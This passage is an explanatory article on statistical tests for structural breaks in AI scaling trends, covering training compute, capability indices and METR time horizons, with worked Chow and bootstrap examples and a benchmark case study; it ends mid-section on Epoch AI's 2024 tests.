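# Detecting structural breaks in AI scaling trends, and whether adaptive learners can tell when extrapolation fails

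## What an AI scaling trend is and how extrapolating it can fail

An AI scaling trend is a roughly constant rate of growth, sustained over years, in the resources behind AI systems or in their abilities. Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Many AI forecasts simply extend such a line. They fail when growth speeds up or slows down, or when a straight line was the wrong shape from the start.

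A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process behind a series, such as its growth rate. The idea comes from econometrics, where David Hendry argued that unstable coefficients often caused forecasts to fail and that economists should routinely test for stability. Economists often have decades of monthly or quarterly figures to test, but a chart of frontier AI models (those that set a record, or ranked near the top, on release) may have fewer than twenty points, each an estimate.

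### The three kinds of series

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI compiles a large public database of it and counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training compute at release. Some developers publish the figure. For the rest, *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the database, describes two main methods. The first counts operations, which for an ordinary language model total about 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data. The second multiplies the hardware's running time by the speed it is assumed to have achieved. For example, the developers of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed that the run achieved 30% of that, which gives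 a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch can estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's benchmark scores. Such estimates are useless for studying how compute affects benchmark scores, and Epoch advises leaving them out of that analysis. The 90% error bands extend a factor of 3 either way for estimates in the "confident" class, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative", the class that includes GPT-4.

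Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Nobody observes it directly. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, each data point requires a compute estimate, a measure of capability and a release date. The rate of progress is the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models capability as C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises per unit increase in ln F, and b represents the quality of the training method. The paper estimates k from families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute, and gets 0.168 on average. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant while b rises, ln F has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year,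 so the compute requirement shrinks by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year. This central estimate is weakly supported, because the answers ranged from 1 to 50 across the three Llama families. The Epoch essay's best guess is a factor of ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

Capability scores condense test results into one number. A single benchmark is poorly suited to measuring a long trend because, as Epoch AI points out, bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining dozens of benchmarks. Every model has a capability C, every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). This is an S-shaped curve that passes 50% where capability equals difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual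 puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Models with ECIs of 140, 145 and 150 should score 25%, 48% and 72% on it, respectively.

Epoch estimates all these numbers jointly from benchmark scores alone, not dates or compute, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Because the units are arbitrary, Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a slope in points per year means nothing by itself, though a relative change in slope does show that progress has sped up or slowed down. Old models' scores can shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the index.

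METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software tasks and defined each task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. They ran each AI agent about eight times per task and fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. They regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

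The trend's slope is much more certain than any single point on it. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But much of that error is shared across models, because an easy sample of tasks raises every model's horizon, so a good part of it cancels out of the growth rate. A worse problem is that the tasks have become too short for the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the last model in its update log, Claude Mythos Preview, was added the same day.

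### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

The same equation underlies all these trend lines: y = a + bt + e. Here t is time in years, y is the base-10 logarithm of the quantity, a is the level at the start, b is the growth rate in powers of ten a year, and e is the error that scatters the points around the line. (ECI needs no logarithm. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the score already behaves like a logarithm.)

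Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5× a year, so the slope b is log₁₀ 5, or 0.699 powers of ten a year. A doubling is log₁₀ 2, or 0.301 powers of ten, so it takes 0.301 / 0.699 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. By the same arithmetic, METR's 207-day doubling time is equivalent to 1.76 doublings a year, or growth of about 3.4× a year.

Errors in compute estimates can also be converted into time, which is worth doing before looking for a bend in the trend. If compute grows 5× a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 3 lies 0.48 log10 units off the line, equal to about eight months of growth. An error of a factor of 31 equals more than two years of growth.

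### Breaks and their lookalikes

Suppose the compute of the largest training run starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and grows 5× a year. The table gives the power of 10 in each year, without noise, for that steady case and for several departures from it.

| What happens | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 24.0 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Outlier in year 3 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
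| Level shift in year 3 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 28.8 |
| Slope change after year 3 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| Smooth curvature | 24.0 | 24.9 | 25.7 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| New measuring method from year 3 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 28.8 |

An outlier is one unusual observation, here a model with four times the compute that the trend implied, after which the series returns to its line. No parameter has changed, so it isn't a break. A level shift is a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old rate, so *a* has changed but *b* has not. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey of the econometrics, calls a break partial structural change when only some coefficients move and pure structural change when all of them do. It notes that holding the stable coefficients fixed can make estimates more precise and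 tests more powerful. In year 3, the outlier and the level shift both produce the same number, 26.7, so no statistical method can tell them apart until another model comes out.

A slope change is a lasting change in b. In the table, growth drops from 5× to 2.5× a year, and by year 6 the series is at one-eighth of the old line's value. The gap keeps widening, so this kind of break makes long forecasts badly wrong.

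Smooth curvature is easy to mistake for a slope change. In that row, growth falls by 0.1 every year, with no special change in year 3. But an analyst who split the series at year 3 would find average growth of 0.8 before and 0.5 after, and might well conclude that the trend broke.

The row for a new measuring method is deliberately identical to the row for a level shift. For example, if Epoch adopted an estimation rule that gave four times higher estimates for every model from year 3 onward, the recorded series would jump even though developers had done nothing differently. Only remeasuring old models with the new method can distinguish the two cases.

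METR's estimate of how fast models' time horizons are growing changed when it enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR re-estimated 14 models, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, with mostly the same models in both fits. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon therefore went from about 26 times GPT-4's to about 61 times, though neither model had changed. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and random noise in the runs, and a small share to a switch in evaluation software. The statistical fit can also change a trend. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut those horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less, which makes the recent part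 of the trend less steep.

More subtly, a trend can appear to break when the instrument stays the same but its units are uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If underlying ability grew at a constant rate, the horizon would therefore rise quickly through that range and more slowly afterwards, and a chart of horizons could bend twice without any break in the ability trend.

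### Extrapolation can fail without a break, and a break can do little harm

Suppose a forecaster in year 3 fits a straight line to the first four points of the curved row. Every point lies within 0.05 of the line, or about 12% in actual compute, which is far inside the error of any real estimate. Extended to year 6, the line reaches 28.85 while the series reaches 27.9, so the forecast is too high by a factor of nine. The series follows the same formula throughout, y = 24 + 0.95t − 0.05t², so the error comes from the choice of a straight line rather than from a change in the trend. Benchmark percentages carry the same risk because they can't exceed 100%. The ARC-AGI scores of 25%, 48% and 72% look like a straight line, but extending that line gives about 95% at an ECI of 155 and 119% at 160. Epoch's formula gives roughly 88% and 95%.

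Algorithmic progress may be a current example. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an influential estimate, found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain may come from growing compute budgets, because a few innovations save more compute at larger scale. If so, slower compute growth would also slow yearly algorithmic progress, and extrapolating the eight-month halving time would fail even though the relation between scale and efficiency had not changed.

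Econometricians have separate tests for the two failures. A break test looks for a change in a model's coefficients. A test for forecast breakdown compares the average size of the model's errors in the period used for fitting with their average size afterwards. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) explains that this second test allows for a model that was wrong from the start.

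Conversely, a real break can hardly matter, depending mostly on how far ahead one is forecasting. If growth in compute fell from 5× to 4× a year, a forecast that assumed the old rate would be 12% too high after six months and nearly twice the actual figure after three years. The six-month error would fall within Epoch's bands. Something similar seems to have happened with capability scores in 2024. Ho and colleagues date a near-doubling of the growth rate to that spring, yet a trend line drawn at the start of September would have only slightly underpredicted scores over the following year.

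The effect of a break on a forecast also depends on how the method uses history. *SynForecast* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial monthly series, each in two versions, with and without a sudden level shift. A method that repeats the last year's values was unaffected unless the shift fell within that year. A neural network that took in only the latest 18 observations lost little accuracy from earlier shifts but a lot from shifts inside that window. Exponential smoothing fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy from any shift six or more observations back. The experiment covered only level shifts, from which a method can recover once it has enough new data, whereas an undetected slope change keeps adding to the error.

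### Hindsight and real time

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) distinguishes dating a break afterwards from detecting it as it happens. In the first, offline problem, the analyst has a complete dataset, tests whether it contains a change, and then estimates where. In the online problem, observations arrive one at a time, and the analyst tries to declare a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare. The detection delay means little unless the false-alarm rate is also reported, because a method that declares a break at every new model has a delay of zero.

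Ho and colleagues dated a break in the AI capability trend to April 2024, using data on models up to November 2025, so they had about 19 months of later evidence. When they tested the same procedure on simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, which makes the short delay much less impressive.

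Forecasters have to work without the later evidence. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a forecaster at METR, revisits the forecaster's January 14 predictions for 2026, made when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. A month later, the predictions for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. The reason could have been a steeper trend, a level shift or one model that did well by luck, and nobody could have known which in February. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask for monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, but they don't specify a statistical rule for detecting discontinuities.

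Forecasters can use several methods to handle a trend that might change. An adaptive learner re-estimates the trend as data arrive and gives recent data more weight. A penalised learner allows the trend to change but applies a penalty to each change, so that a small or brief departure from the trend does not alter the forecast. A tuning parameter sets the size of the penalty. A fixed structural model derives the forecast from stated causes, such as spending and chip prices, and keeps the same form regardless of new data.

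## Testing past data for a break

An analyst who has the whole series can look for a break by fitting one straight line to all the models, then fitting separate lines to the earlier and later ones. The two lines will fit more closely than the single line, so the analyst uses a break test to check whether the improvement is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The Chow test

The standard test for a break at a known date comes from *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960), which showed how to check whether additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones.

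Suppose there are n models and a date at which the trend may have changed. The analyst fits one line, y = a + bt, to all the models, squares each model's distance from the line and adds up the squares. Call the total S₁. Then the analyst splits the models at the date, fits a separate line to each group and adds up the squares again, which gives S₂. The test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

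The numerator is the reduction in squared error per extra parameter. It divides by 2 because two lines have two more parameters than one (a second intercept and a second slope). The denominator estimates the variance of the noise, and it divides by n − 4 because the two lines have four parameters in total. If the trend never changed, the extra parameters only fit noise, and F is usually not far from 1. If the trend did change, the single line fits badly while the two lines still fit well, so F is larger.

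Here is a made-up series of ten models, released six months apart. The score is in powers of ten relative to the first model.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

A single line fitted to all ten models rises by 0.319 per half-year, with a sum of squared residuals S₁ = 0.245. Fitting separate lines to the first four models and the last six gives slopes of 0.250 and 0.411, with a combined sum of squared residuals S₂ = 0.046. So F = (0.199 / 2) / (0.046 / 6) = 13.0.

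If there is no break, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, F exceeds 5.14 only 5% of the time in a series of this length. Under these assumptions, the chance of getting a given F or higher is (1 + F/3)⁻³, which is 0.7% for an F of 13.0.

That p-value holds only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the series. Economists sometimes have such a date. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, give the example of research on whether the US Federal Reserve followed different policy rules under different chairmen. But they warn that a significant result may come from a change at some other date. The made-up series illustrates the problem. These are the results for every split that leaves at least three models on each side:

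| Split after model | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₂ | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| F | 6.5 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

All five values exceed 5.14, so someone who already believed the trend broke at the seventh model would have found support for that, even though the fourth is a much better place to split the data.

### Searching for the date

Analysts of AI trends rarely know in advance which date to test. More often they see a bend in a chart and test for a break there. The ordinary critical value is then too low, because noise makes some dates look like breaks even in a series that never changed, and the analyst has picked the date that looks most like one. If an analyst tests five dates at a 5% threshold, each test gives a false alarm in 5% of stable series, so the chance of at least one false alarm is between 5% and 25%. Picking a date by eye is also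 a search over many dates, but nobody can count the ones the analyst passed over.

The crudest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of dates tried. For the made-up series that gives 5 × 0.7%, or a little over 3%, so the break is still statistically significant. But the correction is too strict because neighbouring splits share most of their data and tend to give false alarms together.

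The sup-F test accounts for the search more precisely. It computes F at every admissible date and compares the largest value with a critical value that allows for the search. ("Sup" is short for supremum, which here means the largest value.) *Structural Breaks in Time Series* traces the idea to Richard Quandt, who in 1960 proposed testing at whichever date gives the largest statistic. But the ordinary F tables don't apply to a maximum, and there was no general solution until Andrews (1993), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The problem was difficult because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break, so in a stable series its estimate has no true value to converge to.

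The test leaves out dates near either end of the sample. In his lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends searching only between 15% and 85% of the way through. A line fits any two points exactly, so a segment of two models would have no error, and even slightly longer segments give erratic slopes. Users can choose how much to trim in the Stata software from *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021). Trimming more leaves fewer dates to search and lowers the critical value, but it also prevents the test from finding a break among the newest models, where forecasters most want to look.

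Andrews (2003), in a corrigendum to the original paper, gives more accurate critical values. For a test in which both the intercept and the slope may change, they are as follows, after halving to put them on the same scale as F:

| Dates searched | 5% critical value |
|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 2.99 |
| Middle 50% of the sample | 5.39 |
| Middle 70% | 5.86 |
| Middle 90% | 6.40 |

Searching the middle 70% therefore nearly doubles the value that F must exceed. The largest F exceeds 5.0 in 10% of stable series, so an analyst who searched but kept the single-date threshold of about 3 would find false breaks in far more than 10% of them.

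These values are for large samples and are too low when there are few observations. In the ordinary test for a break at a single date, for example, the threshold is 5.14 with ten points, compared with 2.99 in a large sample. The theory also assumes that the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. The explanatory variable in an AI trend is the release date, which violates this assumption because it only increases.

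Hansen shows how much this can matter in a regression for forecasting US GDP, fitted to quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The test for a break had a p-value of 0.008 under large-sample theory but 0.106 with a bootstrap, which replaces the theoretical critical value with one from simulated data. With the bootstrap, the break was not significant even at the 10% level, although the sample of about 200 quarters was more than ten times as long as a typical frontier series.

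### How a bootstrap test works

A bootstrap test builds artificial series that have no break but otherwise resemble the real one. In a common version, described by Boldea and Hall, the analyst fits a single line to the whole series and records the residuals, the distances of the points from the line. The analyst then multiplies each residual by a random number, for example +1 or −1 on a coin flip, and adds the result back to the line. This produces an artificial series with constant growth and roughly the original amount of noise. The analyst runs the full search on it, keeps the largest F, and repeats the process, typically 400 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as big as that of the real series.

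A bootstrap accounts for the search for a break because every artificial series goes through the same search. It also accounts for the number of data points and their spacing. Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap, even when the published critical values are valid.

The method still assumes that one model's error doesn't carry over to the next. In many economic series, shocks never fade. Statisticians call this property a unit root, and Boldea and Hall warn that it can be mistaken for a break. Suppose every new frontier model starts from the level of the last one and adds a random gain. This is a plausible description of AI progress, because developers build on earlier models and methods. One unusually large gain then lifts all the later models too. The series drifts away from any fixed line, and two lines may fit it far better than one even though the underlying process hasn't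 changed. A bootstrap that scrambles the residuals destroys the drift, so its p-value will be too small. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* describes tests by Perron and Yabu and by others that keep nearly the same false-alarm rate whether or not shocks fade. But these tests have to estimate how long shocks last, which is hard with fewer than 20 points.

### More than one break

If growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, a test that allows only one break can miss both changes. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the sup-F test to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method tries every allowed combination of dates, fits a line to each segment and keeps the combination with the smallest total squared error. An efficient algorithm makes this search feasible for long series.

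Usually the number of breaks is unknown too. Bai and Perron's double-maximum test compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, commonly five. If it finds evidence of a break, the analyst tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit significantly. Boldea and Hall suggest testing each step at the 1% level when allowing up to five breaks, so that the whole procedure gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

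All the break dates should be estimated together. A shortcut is to find the most prominent break, split the series there and search each part. For many regressions this finds the right dates given enough data, but *Structural Breaks in Time Series* cites a proof by Yang that it fails for breaks in a linear trend, which is the case for AI. With at least three models in each segment, 17 models allow at most four breaks, and a line through three models leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise. Even two breaks require estimating six line parameters and two dates.

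### The objection that a second line always fits better

Adding a second line never worsens the fit, so a better fit alone does not show a break. Both lines could copy the single line, which means S₂ can never be larger than S₁. With no minimum segment length, one could even fit a separate line to the latest model alone and reduce its error to zero.

Break tests require more than a better fit. The F-statistic divides the improvement in fit by the number of extra parameters and compares the result with the remaining noise. The bootstrap also accounts for the choice of break date, because it fits a second line to every artificial series at the date that most improves the fit. A small p-value means that artificial series with no break seldom show as large an improvement as the real series.

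Two straight lines can fit past data better than one even if there was no break, because the trend may be a smooth curve. An analyst has to fit a curve as well to tell the two apart, as Epoch AI did in a comparison of eight shapes.

Two separate lines also allow a jump as well as a change of slope, which can produce odd results. In the made-up series, the second line starts 0.16 below where the first line would have been at the fifth model. The fit therefore implies that the score fell by about 30% just as its growth sped up. Segmented regression rules this out by making the lines join:

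y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) + e

Here τ is the date of the bend. The slope is b before τ, when the last term before the error is zero, and b + c afterwards. The best-fitting bend for the made-up series is at the fifth model, where growth rises from 0.21 to 0.40 per half-year. The slope ratio (growth after the break divided by growth before it) is 1.9, compared with 1.6 for the separate lines. If the level really shifted, however, forcing the lines to join can make that shift look like a change of slope.

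The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) offers another way to compare these models. It adds a charge for parameters to a measure of misfit:

BIC = n ln(S / n) + k ln n

S is the model's squared error and k is its number of parameters. Lower is better. With ten points, an extra parameter has to reduce the squared error by at least 21% to pay for itself. Counting the break date as one parameter gives these results:

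| Model | Squared error | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.245 | 2 | −32.5 |
| Two joined lines | 0.059 | 4 | −42.1 |
| Two separate lines | 0.046 | 5 | −42.3 |

Both models with a break easily beat the single line, but they are almost tied with each other. Ten points aren't enough to show whether the lines should join at the break.

BIC is lenient with only ten data points, even though it penalizes every parameter. Its formula favors two separate lines over one whenever F exceeds 3.0, which is below the 5.14 required by a Chow test that doesn't adjust for searching for the break date. Boldea and Hall discuss a modified BIC that counts each break date as three parameters, which raises the threshold to 6.5. They find it surprising that applied researchers don't use these modified criteria more often.

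### TasteVal: a break in one measure but not the other

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an AI benchmark, illustrates the whole procedure. It measures how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested proposes the experiments, and a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

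The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 and fitted trends to the 17 that were at the frontier when they came out.

Jaffe and Sherburn computed the Chow F-statistic at every release date that left at least three models on each side, which allows up to 12 splits. The largest F was 26.5, at December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. With 17 models, an F that high means that fitting separate lines before and after the date, instead of a single line, removed about 80% of the squared error. They repeated the search on 3,000 series resampled from the single line's residuals, and fewer than one in a thousand produced an F that large.

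The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it, a slope ratio of 4.7. The 95% interval for the later doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. The earlier doubling time is much less certain, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months, because only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2. The evidence that growth sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular slope ratio.

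Jaffe and Sherburn also ran the search on the performance multiplier, which compares the model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how quickly either reached it. The best break date was again December 11, but the largest F was 7.2 and the p-value was 0.12, so they kept a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

The performance result shows why the correction for searching matters. An F of 7.2 means that a second line more than halved the squared error. An ordinary Chow test at that date would give a p-value of about 0.008, which most analysts would call strong evidence. The F statistic exceeds even Andrews's large-sample threshold of 5.86. Multiplying 0.008 by the 12 possible splits gives about 0.09, so the search accounts for most of the difference between the ordinary p-value and the bootstrap's. BIC is lower for two lines if the break date counts as one parameter,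 but lower for one line if the date counts as three.

The two measures can behave differently because a small gain in the final score can correspond to a large saving in compute. Between Claude Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 1.11 to 1.14 while the compute multiplier rose from 1.29 to 2.30. A forecast of how much AI will speed up research could include a sharp acceleration or none, depending on which measure the forecaster extends. But the result for final scores doesn't prove that their growth was steady, because a test on 17 models has limited power and the scan peaked on the same date.

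Jaffe and Sherburn's other checks support a break in the compute multiplier. When they replaced the release date with the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the break was still at GPT-5.2 (F = 14.5, p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before the break and every 4.6 after it, so faster growth in general capability can't explain the whole change. They also varied how they built the multiplier. At least 91% of the bootstrap draws showed a break in every variant except the one that left out the two newest models, where the share fell to 82%, so the finding depends partly on those models. They didn't fit a smooth curve in any of these checks. The single line's residuals were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that either a break or a gradual acceleration would produce.

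### How precisely a break can be dated

A significant break can still have an uncertain date. To measure the uncertainty, Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. It fell on December 11, the release date of GPT-5.2, in only 48% of the samples. In another 20% it fell at the release of GPT-5.4, and in most of the rest at other nearby releases, such as Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.7. It would therefore be rash to attribute the acceleration to something specific to GPT-5.2.

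Econometricians express this uncertainty as a confidence set, a collection of dates built to include the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. A widely used method, due to Bai, puts an interval around the best-fitting date. The interval is narrower when the estimated break is larger relative to the noise. Elliott and Müller found in *Confidence sets for the date of a single break* (2007) that when the break is moderate in size, these intervals contain the true date much less often than they should.

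Elliott and Müller's method tests each possible break date against the data. The dates that the test doesn't reject form the confidence set, which can have gaps. This set can be very different from Bai's interval. For the doubtful break in US GDP, Hansen estimated a date in the last quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982, while the Elliott–Müller set ran from 1981 to 2011 and didn't contain the estimated date. For a much clearer break in the variance of GDP growth, Bai's interval covered three quarters of 1983, while the Elliott–Müller set covered 13 years. Hansen isn't sure whether the wider sets are too wide, and recommends calculating both.

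Uncertainty about the break date also makes the growth rate after the break less certain. If an analyst treats the best-fitting date as known, the interval for the new growth rate covers only the scatter around one fitted line. It leaves out the different lines that other plausible dates would give. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in *Inference after estimation of breaks*, warn that ignoring this uncertainty can make estimates severely biased and misleading.

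TasteVal shows how much an interval can widen when the break date is estimated rather than fixed. With the break fixed at December 11, the 95% interval for the later doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn chose the date again each time they resampled the tasks and runs, the interval widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months. Most of the widening is at the fast end, perhaps because GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, so a line that starts at GPT-5.4 has to rise further. Over a year, the narrower interval implies that the compute multiplier will grow by a factor of between 6 and 37, and the wider one by a factor of between 5 and 133. Even the wider interval is based on the same 17 models in every resample, so it doesn't allow for chance in which models companies released and when.

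## Breaks in the growth of training compute

Training compute has the longest record of the three kinds of series, going back to the 1950s. Analysts have reported several breaks in it, mostly from looking at charts, and only the earliest has gone largely undisputed.

### The 3.4-month doubling

The field's best-known growth rate comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis also called *AI and Compute*. It covers 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. The fitted trend doubled every 3.4 months, or about 11.5× a year. OpenAI identified four eras from the chart, based on how many chips developers could use at once. A 2019 addendum included older systems and identified two eras instead, with compute doubling about every two years from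 1959 to 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. OpenAI reported no statistical test for the dates separating any of these eras.

The trend was already ending when OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to the data in 2021 and found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute should have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them.

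The apparent size of the failure depends on the estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. OpenAI's ratio implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a later table of notable models, over 200 times less, and gives no reason for the change. On the later figures, GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, held the compute record when AlphaGo Zero appeared. The record grew about 11× a year from AlexNet to GNMT and about 3× a year from GNMT to GPT-3, so the later figures still show a slowdown, but it starts a year earlier.

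The GNMT data point is weak evidence for a break, though. OpenAI estimated GNMT's training compute by multiplying the compute of a smaller training run by about 32, because the production version had used far more data. Epoch's figure is nearly the same as OpenAI's estimate.

### The breaks of 2010 and 2015

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and divided the record into three eras. Training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010, which made the later slope 3.8 times as steep. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times, 16 to 31 months and 5.0 to 6.2 months, are far apart.

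The 2010 start date for the deep learning era comes from the history of the field. Many people date the era from AlexNet in 2012, but by 2010 researchers were already training large models on graphics chips, and a few deep networks had produced competitive results. Starting the era in 2012 changes its doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months, so the evidence for faster growth is strong even though the date is approximate. It is less clear that growth changed abruptly, because only 19 of the systems in the dataset came out before 2010, and Epoch AI later raised the possibility that growth had been accelerating smoothly all along.

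At the second date, late 2015, the trend split into two. Starting with AlphaGo, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. The compute used to train these large-scale models doubled about every ten months, while compute for the rest kept doubling about every six. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a cutoff that reproduced their selection. The cutoff was 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from about the same date.

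Lowering the cutoff to 0.54 increased the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 but lengthened their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, which suggests that the estimated slope is not very sensitive to the cutoff. This is much weaker evidence that there were two groups, because a cutoff of this kind will divide any scattered cloud of points into an upper and a lower part. Sevilla and colleagues said they weren't confident in the distinction.

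They did use it to explain OpenAI's result. Over nearly the same period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017, training compute for their own 31 models doubled every 3.7 months. For models from the next four years it doubled every 4.5 months, and the two uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. A single line fitted to the whole decade gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than in either part, because the first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts twenty times lower, at 5 × 10¹⁹. Leaving out the large-scale models shrinks this drop to a factor of five. The AlphaGo family and a few other expensive projects had raised the end of OpenAI's line and so increased its growth rate.

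### Epoch AI's 2024 tests

In 2024 Epoch AI tested the trend more formally on 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counted as notable if it had over 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or significant use.

Epoch compared a plain exponential with three alternatives. The first, a "discrete acceleration", allows a change in the growth rate, which can be a slowdown despite the name. The second, a discontinuity, also allows a jump in the level of compute. The third is hyperbolic growth, which speeds up continuously. For the first two, Epoch chose the break date with the lowest BIC, keeping at least ten models on each side. It also ran a tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits each curve to nine-tenths of the data and measures the error on the rest, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled datasets.

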